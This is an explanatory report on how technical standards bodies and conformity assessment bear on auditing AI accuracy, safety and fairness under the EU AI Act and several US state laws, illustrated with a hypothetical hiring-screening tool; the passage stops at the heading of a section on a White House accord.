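# Technical standards bodies as auditors of AI accuracy, safety and fairness

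## What do standards bodies do, and how does that differ from auditing?

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out how to make, measure or manage something. Standards cover the threads on screws, the pressure a water pipe must withstand and the records a factory keeps. Standards bodies are the organisations that write or coordinate these documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide and publish many AI standards jointly. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, writes its own. CEN and CENELEC develop standards for Europe, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) does so for the United Kingdom. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, develops measurement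 methods and publishes guidance.

Most standards are voluntary, but a law or contract can refer to one and make it hard to avoid. This has started to happen with AI. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards. Schiff describes lawmakers who agree that AI should be safe and fair but leave standards bodies to work out what those words require. He worries that this moves responsibility from legislators, who answer to the public, to technical bodies that are relatively opaque.

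An auditor collects evidence about a particular product or organisation and judges it against existing requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that ISO and IEC publish for this field, states that somebody has to define those requirements before the audit so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information. Traditionally, a standards body supplies the requirements and leaves the judging to others.

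### Five jobs

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter. Five separate tasks must be done before anyone can have assurance that the software works properly.

A committee of experts writes a standard that applies to every product of a certain kind, and it does not need to see this company's software to do so. Several existing documents are relevant to a screening tool. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites ISO/IEC TS 4213, which contains methods for assessing how well a machine-learning program sorts cases into classes, here "suitable" and "unsuitable". Another document, ISO/IEC TR 24027, covers assessing bias.

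A laboratory, which may be the company's own, then has to measure the system. It runs the software on applicants whose suitability the testers already know and counts the mistakes. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, stress that a test only supplies evidence for an attestation, meaning a formal statement that the product meets the requirements, and does not include one.

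In certification, an outside body reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the requirements are met, and issues a certificate if it does. The standard determines what the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard for certification, covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which a company runs its AI work. A certifier can confirm that the screening company has all of these in place without establishing how many good applicants the software turns away. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the same gap with a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord, and not the heating element, does not show a buyer whether the pot is electrically safe.

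A certificate is worth little if the certifier is incompetent, so there is a fourth job, accrediting. An accreditation body examines certifiers and test laboratories and confirms that they are fit for particular tasks. Britain's national accreditation body is UKAS, and BSI was the first certifier it accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with a standard for accreditors, and peer assessment, in which similar bodies examine one another, can add some confidence. Not every certifier is accredited. ISO tells customers that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

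Public authorities and courts do the last job, which is enforcing the law. The EU AI Act classifies AI for employment as high-risk, the category with the strictest obligations short of a ban. A certifier that finds a fault can refuse or withdraw its certificate, but only the state can impose a fine or force the product off the market.

Agarwal and Nene divide the field slightly differently, into laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. In their scheme, standards bodies develop both the standards and the procedures for testing against them. Academics, researchers and industry supply the tools, and developers and auditors handle certification. Even in this broader role, standards bodies do not judge individual products.

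### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is any check that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. It includes testing, auditing, certification and accreditation. Practitioners classify these checks by the checker's relationship to what is being checked.

If the screening company tests its own software, it is doing a first-party check, or self-assessment. If an employer tests the software before buying it, it is doing a second-party check, because it has an interest as a user. A third-party check comes from an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

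Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an outside consultant who works on an AI company's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party check. The vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. This definition does not mention payment, so a certifier that the company chooses and pays can count as a third party. Independent scrutiny in a stronger sense would require people whom the company did not choose and cannot silence.

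Regulators are hard to classify as first, second or third parties. ISO and IEC count consumer-protection regulators among the organisations that represent users, which makes checks by those regulators second-party. NIST puts government in a separate category because it has a unique role when the requirements are legal.

Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's own declaration is generally good enough when a failure would do little harm, or when penalties and ways of removing bad products are in place. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, requires third-party testing of children's products and backs it with penalties and recalls. When software screens applicants, its mistakes are harder to notice than a broken toy, because rejected applicants seldom find out about them.

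The results of any of these checks can also become outdated. If a maker keeps updating its software, a single test before launch may no longer describe the product a year later. Repeating some or all of the checks to keep the original statement valid is called surveillance.

### Bodies that stay out of checking, and bodies that don't

ISO is the clearest example of the traditional separation between writing standards and certifying compliance with them. It "does not perform certification or issue certificates", and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. A company with an "ISO certificate" therefore got it from someone else. *It's crystal clear no certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains that ISO does not control the certifiers or their accreditors either. The notice concerned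 a standard on social responsibility that ISO had written purely as guidance, so any certificate for it would be a misuse. ISO does influence certification indirectly, because its Committee on Conformity Assessment writes standards that certifiers follow.

Other bodies combine several of the five jobs.

NIST writes guidance, tests AI models and accredits laboratories, but it does not certify the models it tests. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, and in November 2026 it asked for comments on a new draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI; "uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using it.) The draft comes from NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which also evaluates AI models, mainly for security risks.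 In 2026 the centre assessed Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Developers can also volunteer models for a separate NIST programme, AI Technology Evaluation, which tests them on data they have not seen. NIST publishes the scores but does not endorse any product, according to NIST's *FAQs* for the programme.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, goes further by selling certificates. BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* says it funds its national role by selling standards, training, certification and advice. Of its £748.9 million revenue in 2025, 12% came from the division that develops and sells standards, and 80% came from the two divisions that between them sell certification, testing, training and related services. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page offers the text of the AI management standard, a course on it, an assessment to prepare for certification, and the certification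 itself. More than 100 organisations are working with BSI towards a certificate. In November 2025 BSI was also being evaluated as a notified body for the EU AI Act, which is an outside assessor that an EU country designates to check products under EU law.

IEEE licenses outside assessors to examine products against its criteria for CertifAIEd, its certification mark for AI ethics. The company under assessment pays an annual fee. At UL, an American safety organisation, the non-profit UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and its commercial sister organisation, UL Solutions, tests and certifies products.

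Such combinations are legitimate. Carnahan and Phelps include standards organisations among the bodies that may own a certification scheme, alongside regulators, trade associations and consumer groups. But a body that sells certificates cannot claim, as ISO can, to have no stake in who gets one. BSI instead relies on its accreditation by British, Dutch and American bodies as evidence of its impartiality.

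### Steps and results

Standards also differ in whether they prescribe steps to follow (process standards) or a result to achieve (outcome standards). A process standard might require the screening company to record where its training data came from, check for bias before each release and name a manager who is responsible for the results. An outcome standard might require that the software reject no more than one in four suitable applicants.

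Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance-based standards, which specify outcomes, where possible, and illustrate their appeal with a water pipe. A performance-based standard could state the pressure that the pipe must withstand and give a test for it, and manufacturers could then use any material that passes. A standard that instead required copper of a certain gauge and diameter would rule out stainless steel, however well it performed.

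Choosing between outcome and process standards is harder for AI. Schiff accepts that outcome standards leave room for invention but says they can be hard to audit and open to gaming. Process standards are easier to verify but can become box-ticking exercises. He classes NIST's framework as a process standard. ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias, partly addresses outcomes, but documents like this often don't set a numerical threshold, the score at which a result counts as good enough.

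A standard may give ways of measuring a risk without setting the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, discusses such standards in *Role of Standards* (2024). Leaving out the threshold helps a standard survive changes in technology, but it also means that the public cannot take compliance as a sign that anyone has dealt with the risk acceptably. NTIA adds that standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values on their own and may not be equipped to. It concludes that separate legal or regulatory requirements have to set the norms.

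### Counting mistakes

To see what a threshold for the screening tool would look like, suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 500 are suitable. The tool picks 500 people, of whom 400 are suitable.

| | Tool picks | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Unsuitable | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Three measures describe these results, and each divides by a different total.

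- Precision is the share of the people picked who are suitable: 400 out of 500, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the tool picks anyway: 100 out of 500, or 20%.
- The miss rate is the share of suitable people whom the tool rejects: 100 out of 500, or 20%.

An employer with few interview slots will care most about precision, while a suitable candidate has more reason to care about the miss rate. Raising precision can also raise the miss rate. Suppose the company raises the score an applicant needs, and the tool now picks only 300 people, 270 of them suitable. Precision rises to 90% and the false positive rate falls to 6%, but the tool rejects 230 of the 500 suitable people, a miss rate of 46%.

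Whether either version is accurate enough depends on the standard. If the standard requires precision of at least 85%, the stricter version passes and the original fails, but if it requires a miss rate of at most 25%, the results are reversed. A laboratory could measure both versions perfectly and still have no influence over which one reaches the market.

Even the count depends on how the test's designer defines "suitable", because employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The designer might use a recruiter's opinion or the later performance reviews of people the firm did hire. A test method that sets this definition affects every figure in the table.

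### How a standards body becomes an auditor

A standards body can take on part of an auditor's role in three ways.

- Its text decides who passes. This happens when a standard contains a threshold. It can also happen when a law treats following the standard as evidence of obeying the law, as the EU does through a rule called the presumption of conformity.
- It runs the test itself, as NIST has done with face recognition software since 2002.
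- It sets the rules for auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, contains requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

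## How does EU law let a standard take the place of an outside check?

The European Union has treated standards as evidence of compliance since the 1980s, for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act extends this approach to high-risk AI. Regulators presume that a company complies if it follows the right standard. In a few cases, following the standard also lets a company assess its own product when it would otherwise need an outside assessor.

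### The New Approach

Until the mid-1980s, European product laws often contained technical details that national governments had to agree on unanimously, which could take years. In May 1985 the governments adopted a resolution on a "new approach", under which legislators would set only the essential requirements for a product and European standards bodies would write the technical specifications. National authorities would have to presume that a product made to those standards met the essential requirements. The standards would stay voluntary, but a manufacturer that didn't follow them would have to prove compliance in some other way.

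EU law, for example, requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale. Legislators left a standards body to decide how small that is. The European toy standard, EN 71, sets the size of a test cylinder, and a part fails if it fits entirely inside.

The EU updated the system in 2008 and renamed it the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* places the AI Act within this framework, under which the Act sets essential requirements and harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) supply the technical details. But the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and nobody has a test for discrimination equivalent to the cylinder for toy parts. Deciding how differently a hiring tool may treat men and women is much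 more contested than deciding the size of toy parts, and a committee that declines to set a limit is still making a choice.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, the request clarifies which legal requirements the standards should cover. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

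The European Commission made its original request in May 2023, before the Act was final. In 2025 it repealed that request and issued a new one, *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, which refers to the Act as adopted.

JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and can point out problems early, but they don't take part in the drafting.

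A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, during which national standards bodies gather comments in their own countries and vote on the text. Other organisations can comment too. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith counts 17 with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. JTC 21 then revises the draft, and national bodies normally vote again on the final version.

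The standard on quality management was the first to go through these stages. Its draft, prEN 18286, came out on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard, and "EN" a finished one.) The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication and called it the first in support of the Act.

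Publication alone gives a standard no legal effect. The European Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that if the result is positive, it adopts a decision to publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a step lawyers call citation.

About three months passed between the adoption of EN 18286 and its citation. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption to 12 July 2026 and the citation, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

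### What the presumption is worth

Once the Commission has cited a standard, authorities must presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called the presumption of conformity. An annex to the standard maps its clauses to those requirements.

Suppose a regulator suspects that the screening tool from the previous section is too inaccurate. If no cited standard covers accuracy, the company has to show that its tool meets the Act's requirement. It may have to defend its choice of measure, its test data and the score it treated as good enough. If a cited standard does cover accuracy and the company has followed it, the regulator has to show that the tool falls short.

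How much this protects job applicants depends on whether the standard sets an accuracy threshold. If it only required the company to choose a measure, justify the choice and record the score, the stricter version of the screening tool could meet every requirement while rejecting 46% of suitable applicants. The law would still presume that the tool was accurate enough.

Companies can ignore the standards. If they do, Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, requires them to document how else they will meet the requirements. Large companies with their own lawyers and test laboratories may manage this, but for small ones the standard will often be the only practical way to comply.

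### The hiring tool's route

Article 43 of the Act decides who carries out the conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. Much depends on Annex III, a list of eight areas in which the Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential services, such as credit and public benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
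8. justice and democratic processes

For areas 2 to 8, Article 43 requires internal control, which is the Act's name for self-assessment. The screening tool falls under employment, so its maker never has to involve a notified body.

Annex VI to the Act sets out what the maker does instead. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) and registers the tool in an EU database. If it later modifies the tool substantially, it has to repeat the assessment. For a tool that keeps learning after sale, changes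 that the maker planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

Before the tool goes on the market, no outsider has to read its documentation or run it on any applications. Once it is on the market, regulators can demand the documentation and data.

The Act doesn't require an outside check of hiring tools or of software that marks exams or scores loan applicants, so the standards don't replace one. Makers use the standards to check their own products, and products that meet them are presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standards cover.

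The Commission could change this without a new law. Article 43 lets it bring areas 2 to 8 under notified bodies, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The European Parliament and the national governments can block the change.

### The face recognition system's route

Now take a company whose software searches a stadium's camera footage for the faces of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, which belongs to area 1. (Software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks, falls outside the category.)

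The starting point is an outside check by a notified body, which assesses the company's quality management system and technical documentation under Annex VII to the Act. The notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the company's own tests don't satisfy it. It also returns periodically to audit the quality management system. The check is not fully independent, because the company chooses and pays the notified body.

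Standards offer a way out. Under Article 43, a biometric provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between the notified body and internal control. It loses the choice if

- there are no harmonised standards, and no common specifications (the Commission's own substitute for them) either;
- it has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist and it has not applied them; or
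- the Commission cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the outside check covers the restricted part.

Here a standard can take the place of an outside check. The company itself decides whether it has applied the standard in full. If it misreads a clause, no notified body will catch the mistake before the software goes on sale.

The notified-body procedure is stricter when the customer is a police force or an immigration or asylum authority. The provider can't choose a commercial notified body, and a public regulator, the market surveillance authority, does the assessment instead. But as the Article is worded, a provider that qualifies for internal control can choose it for police software too, and the regulator then doesn't assess the system before the police start using it.

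The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It kept these rules on Annex III systems but changed who supervises some of those systems. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office will generally be responsible for any outside assessment. The Office must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and bills the provider.

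### AI inside other products

When AI serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, the manufacturer instead uses the assessment procedure in that product's own law. That assessment must include the AI Act's requirements.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps this option, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the article, a manufacturer also does not have to use a notified body merely because its product contains AI.

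The Omnibus removed machinery from this group. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the law covering their product at the same time.

### What the cited standard covers

EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The system must include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design, testing and data management, monitoring after sale, and a process for reporting serious incidents. It must also set out which staff are responsible for what. The Omnibus confirms that these arrangements can be proportionate to the provider's size and lets small and medium-sized companies meet some of them in a simplified way.

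Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard concerns a company's procedures, so it gives no presumption that the screening tool's results are accurate or fair.

It is unclear whether the presumption of conformity can cover Article 17, on quality management. The European Commission's 2025 request describes Article 40, the source of the presumption, as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself. The Commission nevertheless requested a quality management standard, EN 18286, and has now cited it. The Omnibus also refers to a presumption of conformity with providers' obligations, which include Article 17. On the most generous reading, EN 18286 gives a presumption for Article 17 but not for any of Articles 9 to 15.

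No cited standard yet covers accuracy or bias. The table lists the main documents JTC 21 has been preparing at the Commission's request, with their draft numbers.

| Subject | Document | Cited in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | No |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | No |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | No |
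| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | No |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | No |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | No |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | No |

The standard that matters most for fairness, prEN 18283 on bias, is still a draft. A company can use a draft as a guide, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity, even if the draft is nearly finished.

EN 18286 covers the face recognition company's management system but none of the requirements for its software, so following the standard doesn't allow the company to use internal control. If the Act's high-risk duties applied today, the company would need a notified body.

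### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

When JTC 21 began work on EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 already existed and companies had started to buy certificates for it. European standards bodies often adopt ISO texts unchanged, but the European Commission asked for a new standard because, according to its FAQ, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. The FAQ is not a legal ruling, but the Commission also decides which standards to cite.

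For example, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act define risk differently. The standard defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which a company can apply to its own objectives, such as avoiding lawsuits or launching on time. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A screening tool that turns away good applicants without anyone noticing might pose little risk to its maker in the ISO sense but considerable risk under the Act.

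BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares Article 17 point by point with the older standard, ISO/IEC 42001. BSI finds nothing in the older standard on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or a strategy for complying with the Act. The standard contains controls on data management, but an organisation can choose which ones to apply. BSI has a commercial interest in customers wanting both standards, and it presents EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001. Still, the gaps it lists are consistent with the Commission's explanation.

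A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may well have done much of what Article 17 requires, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission's 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until the end of April 2025. A replacement request moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. By then, none of the requested standards had reached public enquiry.

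In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to catch up. A draft that passed its enquiry could now go to publication without a second vote, and small groups of experts would finish the drafts that were furthest behind. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. EN 18286 still went through a final vote.

Skipping the second vote saves time, but it removes national bodies' chance to reject changes made after the enquiry. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system that would make it faster and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has pressed for more openness about how the AI standards are developed, most recently in *Commission asked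 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. In late 2025, with the standards unfinished, the Commission proposed that companies should have to comply only once standards and other support were in place (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

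Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates. Under the Omnibus, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the screening tool and the face recognition software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus cites late standards as a reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Another stated reason is that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much.

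Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, but their absence helped delay the Act's binding requirements for hiring tools by 16 months. The new dates are fixed, so missing standards should not automatically cause another delay. If the bias standard is still missing in December 2027, companies will have to meet the requirements without it, unless legislators delay them again.

The timetable is tight. EN 18286 was cited just under a year after its public enquiry began. A standard moving at the same pace would have to start its enquiry by about mid-December 2026 to be cited before the Annex III duties begin. Skipping the second vote would allow a little more time.

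Even then, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model. A company that sells the first copy of its screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling copies for years without any conformity assessment, provided the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Because a significant redesign ends the exemption, the rule could give some companies a reason to leave an old tool as it is.

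### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself, as common specifications, if the standards bodies have not produced an adequate standard. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four problems must have followed: no standards body accepted the request, the standard is late, it does not comply with the request, or it does too little to address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard covering the same requirements and no prospect of one within a reasonable period.

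The missed deadlines satisfy one of the four grounds. It is harder to judge whether a citation is still likely "within a reasonable period", and every sign of progress in JTC 21 weakens the case for intervening. When the Omnibus became law in July 2026, it listed common specifications among the aids that were also late.

Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, and they could also let the face recognition company use internal control. They are harder to ignore than a standard, though, because a provider that does not follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

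The fundamental rights ground could matter for prEN 18283, JTC 21's draft standard on bias. If JTC 21 delivers a standard that the Commission considers too weak, the Commission can refuse to cite it and set its own requirements, including numerical limits. It would then have to defend those limits publicly, and representatives of national governments would vote on them.

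## How do the United States and Britain use standards in overseeing AI?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general AI law like the EU's, and neither lets AI companies earn a presumption of conformity by following a standard. Some American state laws refer to standards, mostly as something a company can point to if it ends up in court. Six large AI companies have also promised the White House that they will adopt minimum standards for their own safety controls. Britain is trying to build a market of firms that check AI systems, but companies can decide whether to hire one.

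### The Texas defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it. Penalties range from $10,000, for a violation the company could have fixed, to $200,000, for one it couldn't.

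The Act shields a company that "discovers a violation of this chapter" in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes there has been a violation;
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave;
- following guidelines from state agencies; or
- "an internal review process".

NIST's work matters only for the last of these, internal review. Internal review counts if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework. The company can instead follow "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems". The Act doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001, so a court would have to decide whether a management system standard qualifies.

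As the statute is worded, substantial compliance with the NIST profile is a defence only if the company also discovered the violation through its internal review. If the attorney general uncovers a violation the company missed, compliance with the profile doesn't provide this defence. A company that finds a violation by testing its software has the defence without following any framework. Some summaries describe the defence more broadly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), for example, lists substantial compliance alone as a safe harbour (a rule that protects a company from liability).

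No outsider has to confirm that the company complies with the profile. The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice before suing, and a company that fixes the problem and documents the fix within that time avoids the lawsuit.

A standard could do even less for fairness under this Act. Suppose the screening tool rejects 20% of suitable men and 46% of suitable women. Under the Act, a disparate impact, meaning a difference in results between groups, is not enough by itself to show intent to discriminate. The attorney general would need other evidence, however carefully a standard had defined how to measure the difference. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

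### Colorado's defence, repealed before it took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave standards a larger role. Companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. They could show this by "maintaining a risk management program consistent with" NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, describes following NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a legal defence under the Act.

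An employer using the screening tool could have relied on its own procedures as evidence of care, regardless of the tool's miss rate. But the Act also required annual impact assessments.

None of this ever applied, because legislators replaced the Act before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In April the AI company xAI had challenged the Act in federal court, mainly on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement until the state had finished its rules or amended the law, as the law firm Alston & Bird recounts. The governor signed the new law on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

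Colorado's replacement for its AI Act applies from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It requires companies to disclose their use of automated decision-making and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It drops the original Act's duty of reasonable care, risk management programme, impact assessments, legal defences and every reference to algorithmic discrimination. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says this last change leaves algorithmic discrimination to existing anti-discrimination law.

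Colorado's AI law no longer makes following NIST's framework a defence, though an employer can still tell a court that it does so. Losing the defence matters less because the new law also removes the duty that the defence applied to. Removing that duty is the bigger change for job applicants. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements.

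### Illinois orders audits

Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws in 2026 on third-party audits of AI. Only the Illinois law requires any company to undergo an audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents the laws as parts of one movement. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised lawmakers on some of the bills.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit it annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. The attorney general can seek penalties of up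 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft or attack, and governs itself. The auditor then checks whether the developer is "actually adhering to their stated protocols", in the words of the law firm Akerman. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made precise commitments.

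The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted report must be public, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general must also receive the report, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. Publication lets outsiders criticise a weak framework, a problem the audit doesn't address.

California's existing frontier AI law requires large developers to describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards into their frameworks, but it doesn't prescribe any particular standard. An Illinois auditor would hold a developer to a NIST or ISO document only to the extent that the developer had written it into its framework.

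Illinois requires the outside check based on a company's size, and following a standard doesn't exempt the company. The company that sells the screening tool is unlikely to be a frontier developer, so the Illinois law wouldn't apply to it. New York City separately requires bias audits of hiring tools.

### California designates auditors

California took a different route with two laws signed on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics and methods to use.

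California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. An applicant must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider existing documents from standards bodies, government agencies and auditors. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

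An earlier version of the law would have given the state a larger role. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have set up a commission to publish minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards to identify systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The final law has no such commission.

SB 813 also states explicitly that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. But an audit can help a company in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge or jury can give the audit weight and still find against the company. Failing to follow such a standard doesn't create liability by itself.

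The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition. CIO Dive reports that the register will include standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. California regulates who may conduct an AI audit but does not require companies to have one.

Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. HB 797 requires the legislature's technology commission to study the licensing of independent verification organisations and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. HB 797 itself does not require companies to be audited or give any standard legal effect.

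### Federal proposals

These state efforts leave evaluators without common methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a developer lacks. But it warns that tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure are "notoriously difficult" to construct, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same model in different ways.

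The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) AI Act, a bill that Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito first introduced in 2024, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidelines for evaluating AI systems. The guidelines would cover both developers' internal checks and outside evaluations, and an advisory committee would recommend qualifications for outside evaluators. The bill would make evaluations easier to compare, but it would neither require companies to have them nor protect companies that do.

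Another federal proposal, a legislative framework the White House published in 2026, would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). GLACIS reports that only Congress or a court can override these laws, and that neither had done so as of June 2026. If Congress enacted the framework, the Illinois audit requirement could end before any audit takes place.

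### The White House accord

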